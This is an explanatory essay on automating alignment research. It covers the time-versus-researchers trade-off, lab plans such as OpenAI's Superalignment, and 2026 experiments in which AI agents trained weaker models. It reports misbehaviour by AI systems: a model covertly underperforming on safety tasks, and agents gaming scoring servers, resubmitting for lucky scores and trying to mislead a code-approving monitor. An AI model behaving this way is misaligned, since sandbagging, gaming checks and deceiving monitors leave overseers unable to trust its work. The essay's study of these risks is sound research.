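# Automated alignment research and the trade-off between time and researchers

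## How extra time is weighed against extra researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It concerns a system's aims, so an aligned system can still be incompetent or harmful. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on using AI to oversee AI, notes that an aligned system might try to do what its user asked and fail out of stupidity, or might faithfully run a phishing campaign for a scammer. Safety research is broader and includes alignment research, evaluations of what AI systems can do, monitoring of systems in use, and other work that lowers risk from AI. Far more people work on capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable, than on safety research.

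Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, including AI that can do most research. People who work on AI risk worry that it will arrive before anyone knows how to align it. More time would help, and so would more alignment researchers. Effort put into one is mostly unavailable for the other, so choosing between them requires a common measure.

A newcomer with technical training has to choose between running experiments and trying to persuade laboratories and governments to slow down. Funders choose between research groups, advocacy and training programs, and also decide when to spend. On timing, Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that people who can do direct work now should probably plan for fully automated AI research to arrive early, while funders may do more good by planning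 for a later arrival, because their money and staff would have longer to grow. The comparison is harder when the same work adds researchers but can also reduce the time available, as when a training program produces safety researchers but sends a few of its graduates into capabilities research.

### The rule for human researchers

Suppose p people do alignment research, and measure their output in researcher-years, a researcher-year being the work one human researcher does in a year. If transformative AI is n years away, one more researcher who starts today adds n researcher-years before it arrives. A delay of m years gives all p people m more years, so it adds m × p. Someone choosing between research and delay should choose delay when

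m × p > n.

The exchange rate between time and researchers is the number of added researchers that would do as much good as one added year before transformative AI. Total work is people times years, so the exchange rate is p/n, where p is the number of researchers and n is the number of years. With 600 researchers and ten years, one extra year adds 600 researcher-years, as much as 60 extra people would add by working all ten years. The extra year increases total work by 10%, as would adding 10% more researchers.

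The rule seems easy for one person to meet. Someone who works on delay for the full ten years breaks even by postponing transformative AI by 10/600 of a year, or about six days.

The exchange rate, meaning the number of new researchers worth as much as one extra year, rises as the field grows, because more people use that year. It also rises as the arrival date approaches, because a newcomer has less time to contribute. With five years left, the rate is 120.

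Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez based a career recommendation on this multiplier in their November 2022 post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. They had previously urged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working to buy time, and they wanted roughly half to do so. They mostly meant work other than campaigning, such as evaluations alarming enough that a laboratory holds back a model, papers that turn theoretical worries into experiments, and meetings between safety researchers and laboratory staff.

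Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who buys the field an extra year gives that year to the best researchers too. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 600 researchers are each worth 50 median ones. The field then amounts to 1,090 median researchers, and the break-even delay for a median researcher falls from six days to a little over three. They also reported a rough calculation in which an hour of a researcher's time spent on buying time yields 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. They were still revising the calculation and had not published it, so it is weak evidence.

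### How much delay one person can cause

The rule depends on m, which nobody has measured. In a comment on Akash Wasil's cross-post of the piece, Linch suggested a way to guess it. Linch estimated that about 300 people work on alignment and about 30,000 on capabilities, and concluded that work on delay would on average be 100 times less efficient than alignment research.

Suppose a person working for delay cancels out only one capabilities researcher, slowing AI progress by one part in 30,000. Over a year, each of the 300 alignment researchers gains a thirty-thousandth of a year, or a hundredth of a researcher-year in total. The same person would have contributed a full researcher-year by doing research directly, so to break even they must cancel out 100 capabilities researchers. The m × p rule still holds, and this figure shows how large an effect it requires. An evaluation that causes a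 large laboratory to hold back a model for a month might well have that effect, but a conference talk probably would not.

The ratio of AI researchers to alignment researchers is uncertain. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay written when OpenAI had about 400 staff and about seven researchers on its scalable alignment team, put the number of AI researchers at 100,000 or more and the ratio at about 300 to one. But many of those people work on things that bring transformative AI no closer, so canceling out their work would add no time.

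The value of m may also be negative. In a reply to the 2022 post, the commenter habryka argued that many attempts to buy time have the opposite effect, because telling people how powerful and dangerous AI will become makes some of them want to help build it. In his view, talented people who took jobs at capabilities laboratories to gain influence had mainly helped to build the technology faster. He also feared that a turn to advocacy would make a research community less honest. The multiplier applies to mistakes as well. If an effort brings transformative AI forward by one week, 600 people each lose a week of research, which adds up to more than eleven researcher-years. Habryka still counted buying time among the best candidates for his own work, but he objected to sending thousands of people to do it.

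Larsen and colleagues accepted that clumsy outreach can backfire. Larsen himself thought the strongest argument against their proposal was that slowing the more careful laboratories could let a less careful developer overtake them.

### Work that adds researchers and speeds up AI

A person can also add research time by recruiting others. Someone who brings in six people, each of whom then does alignment research for ten years, adds 60 researcher-years, as much as a delay of about five weeks would add for a field of 600. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving, similarly argues that many recent hires at large safety organizations would have more impact by founding or joining groups that recruit and train others. Coefficient Giving has surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% of them named a specific field-building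 project among the most important factors in their choice of path, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours. People are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, so the survey probably overstates how many of them entered the field because of these projects.

A drawback of recruiting more alignment researchers is that some end up in capabilities research. MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors, responded to critics on this point in 2023 with its own estimates of its impact. It judged one additional median scholar working on safety to be worth 5 to 10 additional median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities research doesn't affect the danger and safety has more easy problems left. It also thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five extra capabilities researchers.

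The m × p rule gives a way to test such a program without counting capabilities researchers. Suppose the program adds 30 safety researchers to a field of 600, with ten years to go before transformative AI. The gain is 300 researcher-years. If the program also brings transformative AI forward, the enlarged field loses 630 researcher-years for each year lost, so the program does net good as long as it shortens the wait by less than about six months. No single training program would plausibly shorten it that much, but a research breakthrough that makes AI systems much more useful might. *A note about differential technological development* rejects even trades that this arithmetic favors, because some research must happen in sequence and extra people cannot make up for lost years.

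### How many researchers there are

Applying the rule requires a value for p, and the available counts are rough. Transformer puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 in 2018 and about six times as many by 2025. The later figure agrees with McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists individual organizations and arrives at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research, up from about 300 in his 2022 estimate. Another 500 or so work on policy, governance and advocacy.

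McAleese looked at each organization's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at its number of safety researchers. He credits Google DeepMind with 30; a reader thought the team had passed 40. Another reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for past years, inferred that McAleese keeps finding people he had missed, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Part of the upward revision comes from the new edition's method, which assigns each organization its present headcount for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. McAleese conceded that his figure of about 50 for 2015 was too high after a reader who remembered the period guessed 30 at most. *Building the field of AI safety* likewise gives a figure of only a few dozen people working full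 time on risks from advanced AI in 2017. If the early counts are too high, the field has grown faster than the 21% a year that McAleese fitted to them.

People also disagree about who counts as an alignment researcher. In the June 2026 post *PSA*, two people who work in AI safety claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans. As exceptions, they named the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter replied that research on today's models is also relevant to later ones, and that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The writers soon called their original title needlessly provocative. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from how alignment research is defined, since evaluations and monitoring are safety research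 but not alignment research in the narrow sense.

A count of 600 is a fair middle figure, and the table shows how much the exchange rate would change with a different one.

| Researchers in the field | 5 years left | 10 years left | 20 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 600 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| 1,200 | 240 | 120 | 60 |

The number of researcher-years in an extra year differs by a factor of four between the smallest field and the largest, but growth matters more. An extra year comes at the end of the wait, when the field is at its largest. If a field of 600 people grew by 21% a year, the year added after ten years would contain about 4,000 researcher-years rather than 600.

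### What automation does to the rule

The field's growth already makes it less accurate to assume that every year contains about the same amount of labor. Laboratories plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research shortly before or during the arrival of transformative AI, which would make the assumption false. Suppose AI systems one day supply labor equal to 600,000 human researchers. By the m × p rule, a year at that point would hold as much work as a thousand years of the present field of 600 people, and matching it in ten years would take 60,000 people. The value of an extra year therefore depends on when it comes. A delay before AI systems can do the research mostly adds years of work by 600 people, while a delay afterwards adds years of work equal to that of 600,000.

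The rule also assumes that all the labor is human. Human researchers take years to train and are hard to find. Forethought observes that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can run as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without searching for candidates. But the same systems can also do capabilities research. A funder can add human alignment researchers while leaving the speed of AI progress roughly unchanged. With AI labor, the amount of alignment research and the speed of AI progress may increase together, which may leave less time to use the extra research.

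Finally, the rule assumes that a thousand researchers always do a thousand times the work of one. That assumption is doubtful even for humans. A comment under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* contrasts the Apollo program, which took about 400,000 workers, with the law of gravitation, which took one person, Newton. The assumption is more doubtful for copies of one AI system, because they may all make the same mistake.

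Larsen and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022. They valued a year "at the end" above an earlier one, and thought it plausible that a year of alignment research with AI assistants would be worth 5 to 10 times a year without them, provided that the assistants helped alignment more than capabilities or that people could buy time after the assistants existed. Their multiple was a guess, far below the thousand in the example above, and the condition is still in dispute. The comparison of years with researchers now depends on how much useful alignment research a late year would contain, and on whether safety gains as much from AI labor as capabilities do.

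## Plans to have AI systems do alignment research

The amount of alignment research done in a late year would depend partly on whether developers set AI systems to do it. Jan Leike, who then led the alignment team at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 that they should. He thought humans might not be able to find a complete solution to the alignment problem, so he suggested a smaller goal: an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He called this an alignment MVP, after the "minimum viable product" that a new company builds first.

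Leike wrote that the field then had more ideas than people to pursue them. A laboratory can buy computing power faster than it can train researchers, so a system that did the research would let the laboratory turn money into alignment progress. The system wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things at once. It wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned either, because alignment research requires no access to the open internet and a system that holds back some of what it knows can still be useful.

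The proposal depends heavily on the claim that judging research is easier than producing it. Leike repeated the claim in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours and gave it as his reason for expecting so much from automation. If he is right, researchers could ask a model for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keep the best. But reading a million ideas at an hour each would take 500 researcher-years, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. That is most of a year's work for a field of 600. AI systems would have to do nearly all the judging too, and people would need some reason to trust their judgments.

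Leike argued that human research faces the same obstacle, because people who can't recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI help won't adopt a good one written by a human. That is fair for any single proposal, but human researchers produce few enough proposals that colleagues can argue over the important ones for years, and automation would take that away. Leike pointed out a different drawback, that a system able to do alignment research could probably do capabilities research too.

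### Superalignment

Training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of three pillars of OpenAI's alignment work, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The other two were training models with human feedback and training them to help humans evaluate AI output. OpenAI made automation its main focus in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. It set a four-year deadline of July 2027 because OpenAI believed superintelligence could arrive before 2030.

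The announcement divided the work of aligning the first automated researcher into three steps:

1. **Training.** Researchers would train the system on tasks that humans find hard to grade, with other AI systems helping to grade them. They would also study how its behavior carries over to tasks that nobody can supervise.
2. **Validation.** They would automate the search for bad behavior, and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
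3. **Stress-testing.** They would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that people only had to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation of models.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, 20% of the first year's amount would have been 2.5% of the fourth year's.

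The team did not reach that goal. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, drew on about six people who knew the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One of them said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 to 2% a year with most of the compute arriving at the end. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

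The size of the shortfall is uncertain because Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike supported the general account when he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. The sources also told Kahn that only Sutskever had enough standing to argue successfully for the team's share. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. A plan that turns compute into alignment research requires someone to win that argument repeatedly against colleagues with products to launch.

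### The loop from one agent to the next

Leike's idea of aligning only the next generation has since become a general model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, describe it as a loop in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They treat AI development as a series of numbered agents, each more capable than the last.

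1. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1.
2. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, and copies of it join the research.
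4. Agent N+1 and the humans do the same for Agent N+2.

Humans delegate more with each round. Early on, agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while humans choose the targets and put together the safety assessment. Later, agents propose whole lines of research and write most of the assessment, and humans act more like a funding body reviewing its grantees. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

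The loop works only if the first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming and each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before.

No earlier agent exists to help test Agent 0, so humans must rely on the methods they already have. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it appropriate to argue that a current model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, though they warn that this may soon stop being true. This argument isn't enough for the loop, because a model too weak to cause severe harm might still be able to spoil a safety experiment.

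OpenAI checks for hidden aims mainly by monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. In September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company can rely on this method less and less. Two months later, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194*, part of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforms on safety research tasks. Lack of ability alone wouldn't explain this. The covert underperformance doesn't prove that the model is pursuing a hidden goal, but a scheming model that wanted to hold back alignment research would behave the same way.

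The requirement of small steps is easier to defend as a description of how AI has progressed so far. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity, that general capabilities don't jump suddenly while inputs such as compute and research effort grow gradually. They deliberately set no limit on how fast this happens in calendar time. If AI labor made progress ten times as fast, a developer could take ten small steps in the time that one takes now, and each would still need a safety assessment.

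Smaller steps make each assessment easier but increase the number of assessments, and the risks add up. Suppose every assessment is accurate and puts the chance that the next agent is scheming at 2%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten successive agents is scheming is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

To keep the total below 2%, a developer would have to bring the risk at each step down to about 0.2%.

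Bowkis and colleagues worry most that errors in the research will go unnoticed and make a dangerous agent look safe. The loop can also fail in a more benign way, when Agent N and the humans find no method for aligning Agent N+1. The developer then knows that it has failed. Extra time is especially valuable then, because Agent N can keep working on the problem for as long as the developer can hold Agent N+1 back.

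### Whether an alignment MVP is easier to build

All of this assumes that humans can build an alignment MVP in the first place. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that they can if they could have solved the whole problem unaided. He defines an alignment MVP more strictly than Leike did, as AI labor that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. His argument runs as follows:

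1. An alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if humans could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also work out how to build an alignment MVP.
3. Once they had one, they could still build the aligned superintelligence, now with its help.
4. So the route through an alignment MVP is open whenever the humans-only route is, and it may be open when the humans-only route is closed.

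On one reading, the premise is true by definition. An aligned superintelligence would safely do alignment research better than any human, so it would count as an alignment MVP, and the easiest alignment MVP to build can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. But the plans use an alignment MVP as a step towards superintelligence, so they need a weaker system that is no harder to align than a superintelligence. The definition doesn't guarantee that such a system exists.

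Shah and colleagues observe that a system becomes harder to supervise the further its abilities exceed its overseer's, so people should find a system near the level of human experts easier to check than a superintelligence. There could be exceptions. For example, researchers might discover a mathematical design that guarantees good behavior in one kind of superintelligence but is useless for the systems that laboratories now train. Carlsmith could answer that they should first build a weaker version of the same design, which they probably could do in most cases.

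A more serious difficulty is that an alignment MVP could be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence and still arrive too late to do useful research. A team with three years might fail to build one, even if a team with thirty years would succeed in aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith does think the MVP route is likely to be faster for a given amount of time, compute and human labor. He also considers an alignment MVP much easier to build, though he grants that people can dispute this.

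The third step is also open to some doubt, because AI research helps only if people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He would have AI systems do a great deal of this research first, partly to find better ways of judging the rest. The rest includes work on conceptual questions, which people judge mainly by thinking about them, and he considers humanity's record on such questions much weaker.

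Human experts have to do a lot of work before AI systems can start doing alignment research. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of good work to train a system on and few people qualified to grade its attempts. Carlsmith lists this shortage of data among the ways the plan could fail, along with too little time and too little investment in compute and staff. A laboratory that waits for capable systems before collecting examples and hiring graders would spend some of its most valuable months on preparation.

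He nevertheless expects AI systems capable of alignment research to exist before it is too late. He thinks a system able to escape human control could also do this research at the level of top experts. So there would probably be a period when somebody has a system that could do the research and nobody has yet lost control. On this reasoning, the period could last two weeks or two years.

It may also be that no amount of human or AI research at that level would be enough. Developers could then refrain from building superintelligence, or look for ways to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. Carlsmith thinks automated research would still be useful because it could produce evidence of the danger that helps persuade people to hold back.

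### Alignment MVP and hand-off

Carlsmith distinguishes two events that people sometimes treat as one. The first is the arrival of an alignment MVP, an AI system that outperforms every human expert at alignment research. The second is hand-off, the point at which humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. The first can happen long before the second, because the system may still make mistakes that a human supervisor would catch. Supervision needn't slow the work down if people read the results as they come in and intervene only when they see a problem.

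This arrangement would be hard to sustain at scale. With 600 human researchers and AI labor equivalent to 600,000, each human would oversee the output of a thousand researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an early version of the problem, in which the company's AI systems produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. A laboratory in that position can let the work pile up or check less of it. Carlsmith expects the human role to depend on such trade-offs between a little more safety and lost competitiveness, so a developer might reduce supervision even while it still improved safety.

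### What the laboratories plan now

OpenAI currently aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that date on a livestream in the fall of 2025, along with a September 2026 date for an automated "research intern." It was unclear how firmly they meant these dates, since The Information described them as Pachocki's prediction, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* presented them as the company's aims.

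OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached the intern milestone, by its own measurements. The intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, humans stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' work was high-level planning. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, far below a thousand to one. That figure measures running time rather than useful output.

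OpenAI's stated purpose has broadened since 2023, when Superalignment was supposed to produce an automated alignment researcher. The company now plans an automated AI researcher for 2028, which it says "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It says that it wants the system to advance both deep learning and alignment, and that it can't assume alignment will keep pace.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that the first of OpenAI's three priorities is to build the automated researcher, work with it on the alignment problem, and keep people involved as AI systems improve themselves. He wants the company to direct its increasingly automated research toward new alignment methods, and to build the safety argument for more capable systems step by step, much as Bowkis and colleagues describe. OpenAI has passed up chances to make its models better at mathematics research because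 he considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. That decision favors both capabilities and alignment research, so it doesn't settle how OpenAI would divide AI labor between them.

Anthropic has no public target date of this kind. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of how the company's work has changed, which dates the stage at which AI systems build their own successors as "20XX?". Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI systems do most of the development while humans still set directions and judge results. If the systems go on to build their successors unaided, it expects people to move mostly into oversight and verification. It says it is least certain how anyone would solve alignment in that case. The systems might discover new solutions, or small flaws might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. These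 are expectations about AI labor. The document makes firm promises only about other things, such as research on how developers could verify a slowdown.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the company already has its model Claude doing alignment experiments on its own. The stated reason is that automation becomes more important for helping safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

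Google DeepMind treats automation as a way to speed up alignment research rather than as its main aim. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favor methods that a developer can add to its current training process at short notice. Several of these methods use AI labor for supervision, which does not require a system that can run a research program. In one, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, who can penalize mistakes that a person alone would have missed.

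They expect to need more if AI systems start to accelerate AI research. In their summary, they say that their approach "may involve" AI systems taking on more safety tasks. In the detailed discussion, they conclude more firmly that work on reducing risk must ultimately become much faster through AI assistance, because people would otherwise have too little time to react to new problems.

In November 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because of AI. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz) reported that Anthropic had warned prospective investors it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

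OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their 2026 accounts what share of AI labor will go to safety, and that share could matter as much as the date. If a laboratory had AI labor equal to three million researchers, the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023 would give alignment research the equivalent of 600,000 researchers, while 1% would give it 30,000.

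## What automated alignment researchers have done in experiments

AI labor helps alignment only if the AI systems can do the research. In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a research problem and left them to work for days. An agent is an AI model that can run code, search the web and take many steps without a person directing each one. The agents did well on problems that were scored automatically, and badly on two that weren't.

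### Weak models supervising strong ones

People may one day have to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples for a stronger one and gets some of them wrong. The goal is to train the strong model on these labels so that it outperforms the weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

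The teacher had about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the student about four billion. Their main task was to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is what the student achieves after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

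Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Together they worked for 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The conditions of the comparison favored the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could invent new methods, while the humans only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server without limit, which let them fit their methods to the test.

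Most of the agents' ideas were simple and intuitive, but Wen and colleagues called a few alien. One of these, which scored 0.75, checks whether the teacher gave the same label to examples with similar internal representations in the strong model. It combines this check with three other signals and trains the strong model on the half of the data that looks most reliable.

Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals. When the researchers left these suggestions out, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended at a little under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made the agents perform worse, because it stopped them from trying an idea in a small test before running a full experiment.

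The best method partly carried over to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a PGR of 0.94 for judging math answers and 0.47 for judging code, which was still double what human tuning had achieved. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but hurt performance on code.

The researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method might have done better. They suspect they used the method poorly, because they tried only one simple way of drawing out the strong model's own preferences.

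The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

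Calculating a PGR requires the correct labels, which nobody would have when supervising a system smarter than any human. Anthropic hopes that a weak-to-strong method that worked in every domain could be used to train agents to judge research that has no automatic score. The results on code and on Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents haven't found such a method yet.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) turned from this stand-in problem to faults in how models behave. They chose ten, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*,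 drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures, meaning ones that public tests already measure.

For each failure, the researchers picked an open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to train the fault out of it. The process works as follows:

1. Four agents search the literature and write up each earlier method as a short recipe. They do this once, and five research agents share the result.
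2. A research agent reads this survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few ideas and writes up its favorite as a short paper. It can't change the paper after seeing the results.
3. An AI monitor reads the agent's code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies the answers of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper describes the code accurately.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a high-end AI chip.
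5. A separate program tests the trained model and returns a score, which the agent posts for the other four to see.

The agent then starts again from step 2 in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has already tried. A run ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop improving.

On each test, the score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covers:

(result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

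Each failure has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the distance a method covers on each test. A method that covers 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three tests scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent gains little by training a model for a single test.

To reduce deception, the agents trained Google's Gemma-2-2B, a model that would state a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradict it under pressure. The best method covered 82% of the distance. It used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one, which it couldn't do by contradicting everything. Sycophancy was harder to reduce, and the best method covered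 about 26% of the distance.

For all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods for each failure to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and grades the conversations. The trained models did better in almost every case.

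This progress probably made the models less capable in some ways. The researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, math or instruction following, but they tested with so few questions that a method could lower a score by ten points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but drops in all ten are unlikely to be due to chance.

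More searching against the same tests also seems to bring smaller improvements. For each of two failures, Chen and colleagues audited four methods from different parts of the leaderboard. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, the untrained model averaged 8.7 on a ten-point scale of bad behavior. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than the method from the middle. With so few methods audited, this evidence is only suggestive.

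### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

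The comparison favored the agents. The humans wrote down an idea and never saw a score, while the agents revised their methods after every result. The agents' winning entry for each failure was also the best of about 150, so luck probably contributed to its score. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, but a researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

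Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison either, and they describe the human methods as "one-shot" in the current version of their abstract. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model toward its own honest answers. The agents may have won there because they could test refinements and the humans couldn't. A fairer contest would give human researchers the same 48 hours and the same scoring program.

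The difference in cost is less doubtful. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one researcher earned in eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips, which the $22 in the weak-to-strong study included. Neither figure covers the work of preparing the tests.

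The agents cheated less often than in the weak-to-strong study, or at least less successfully. They had to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't extract labels one at a time. An AI monitor read the transcripts of all 1,601 attempts, and the researchers counted 39 of them, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approves code. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

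The true rate could be higher, since Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases of cheating. The researchers also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### From one model to its successor

The agents in these experiments were far more capable than the models they trained, but the loop that Bowkis and colleagues describe needs an AI system to align a successor more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The Opus version scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the researchers used as a rough measure of general ability, and Sonnet 5 scored 156. The Opus version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

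Sonnet 5 could write training examples but couldn't change the training method. The researchers had it address all ten failures at once and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

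The two figures probably understate the difference between the models. Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit specifically, while Anthropic's full training presumably had to address many other kinds of behavior. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. A two-point difference on the index is also very small, so the experiment shows little about larger ones.

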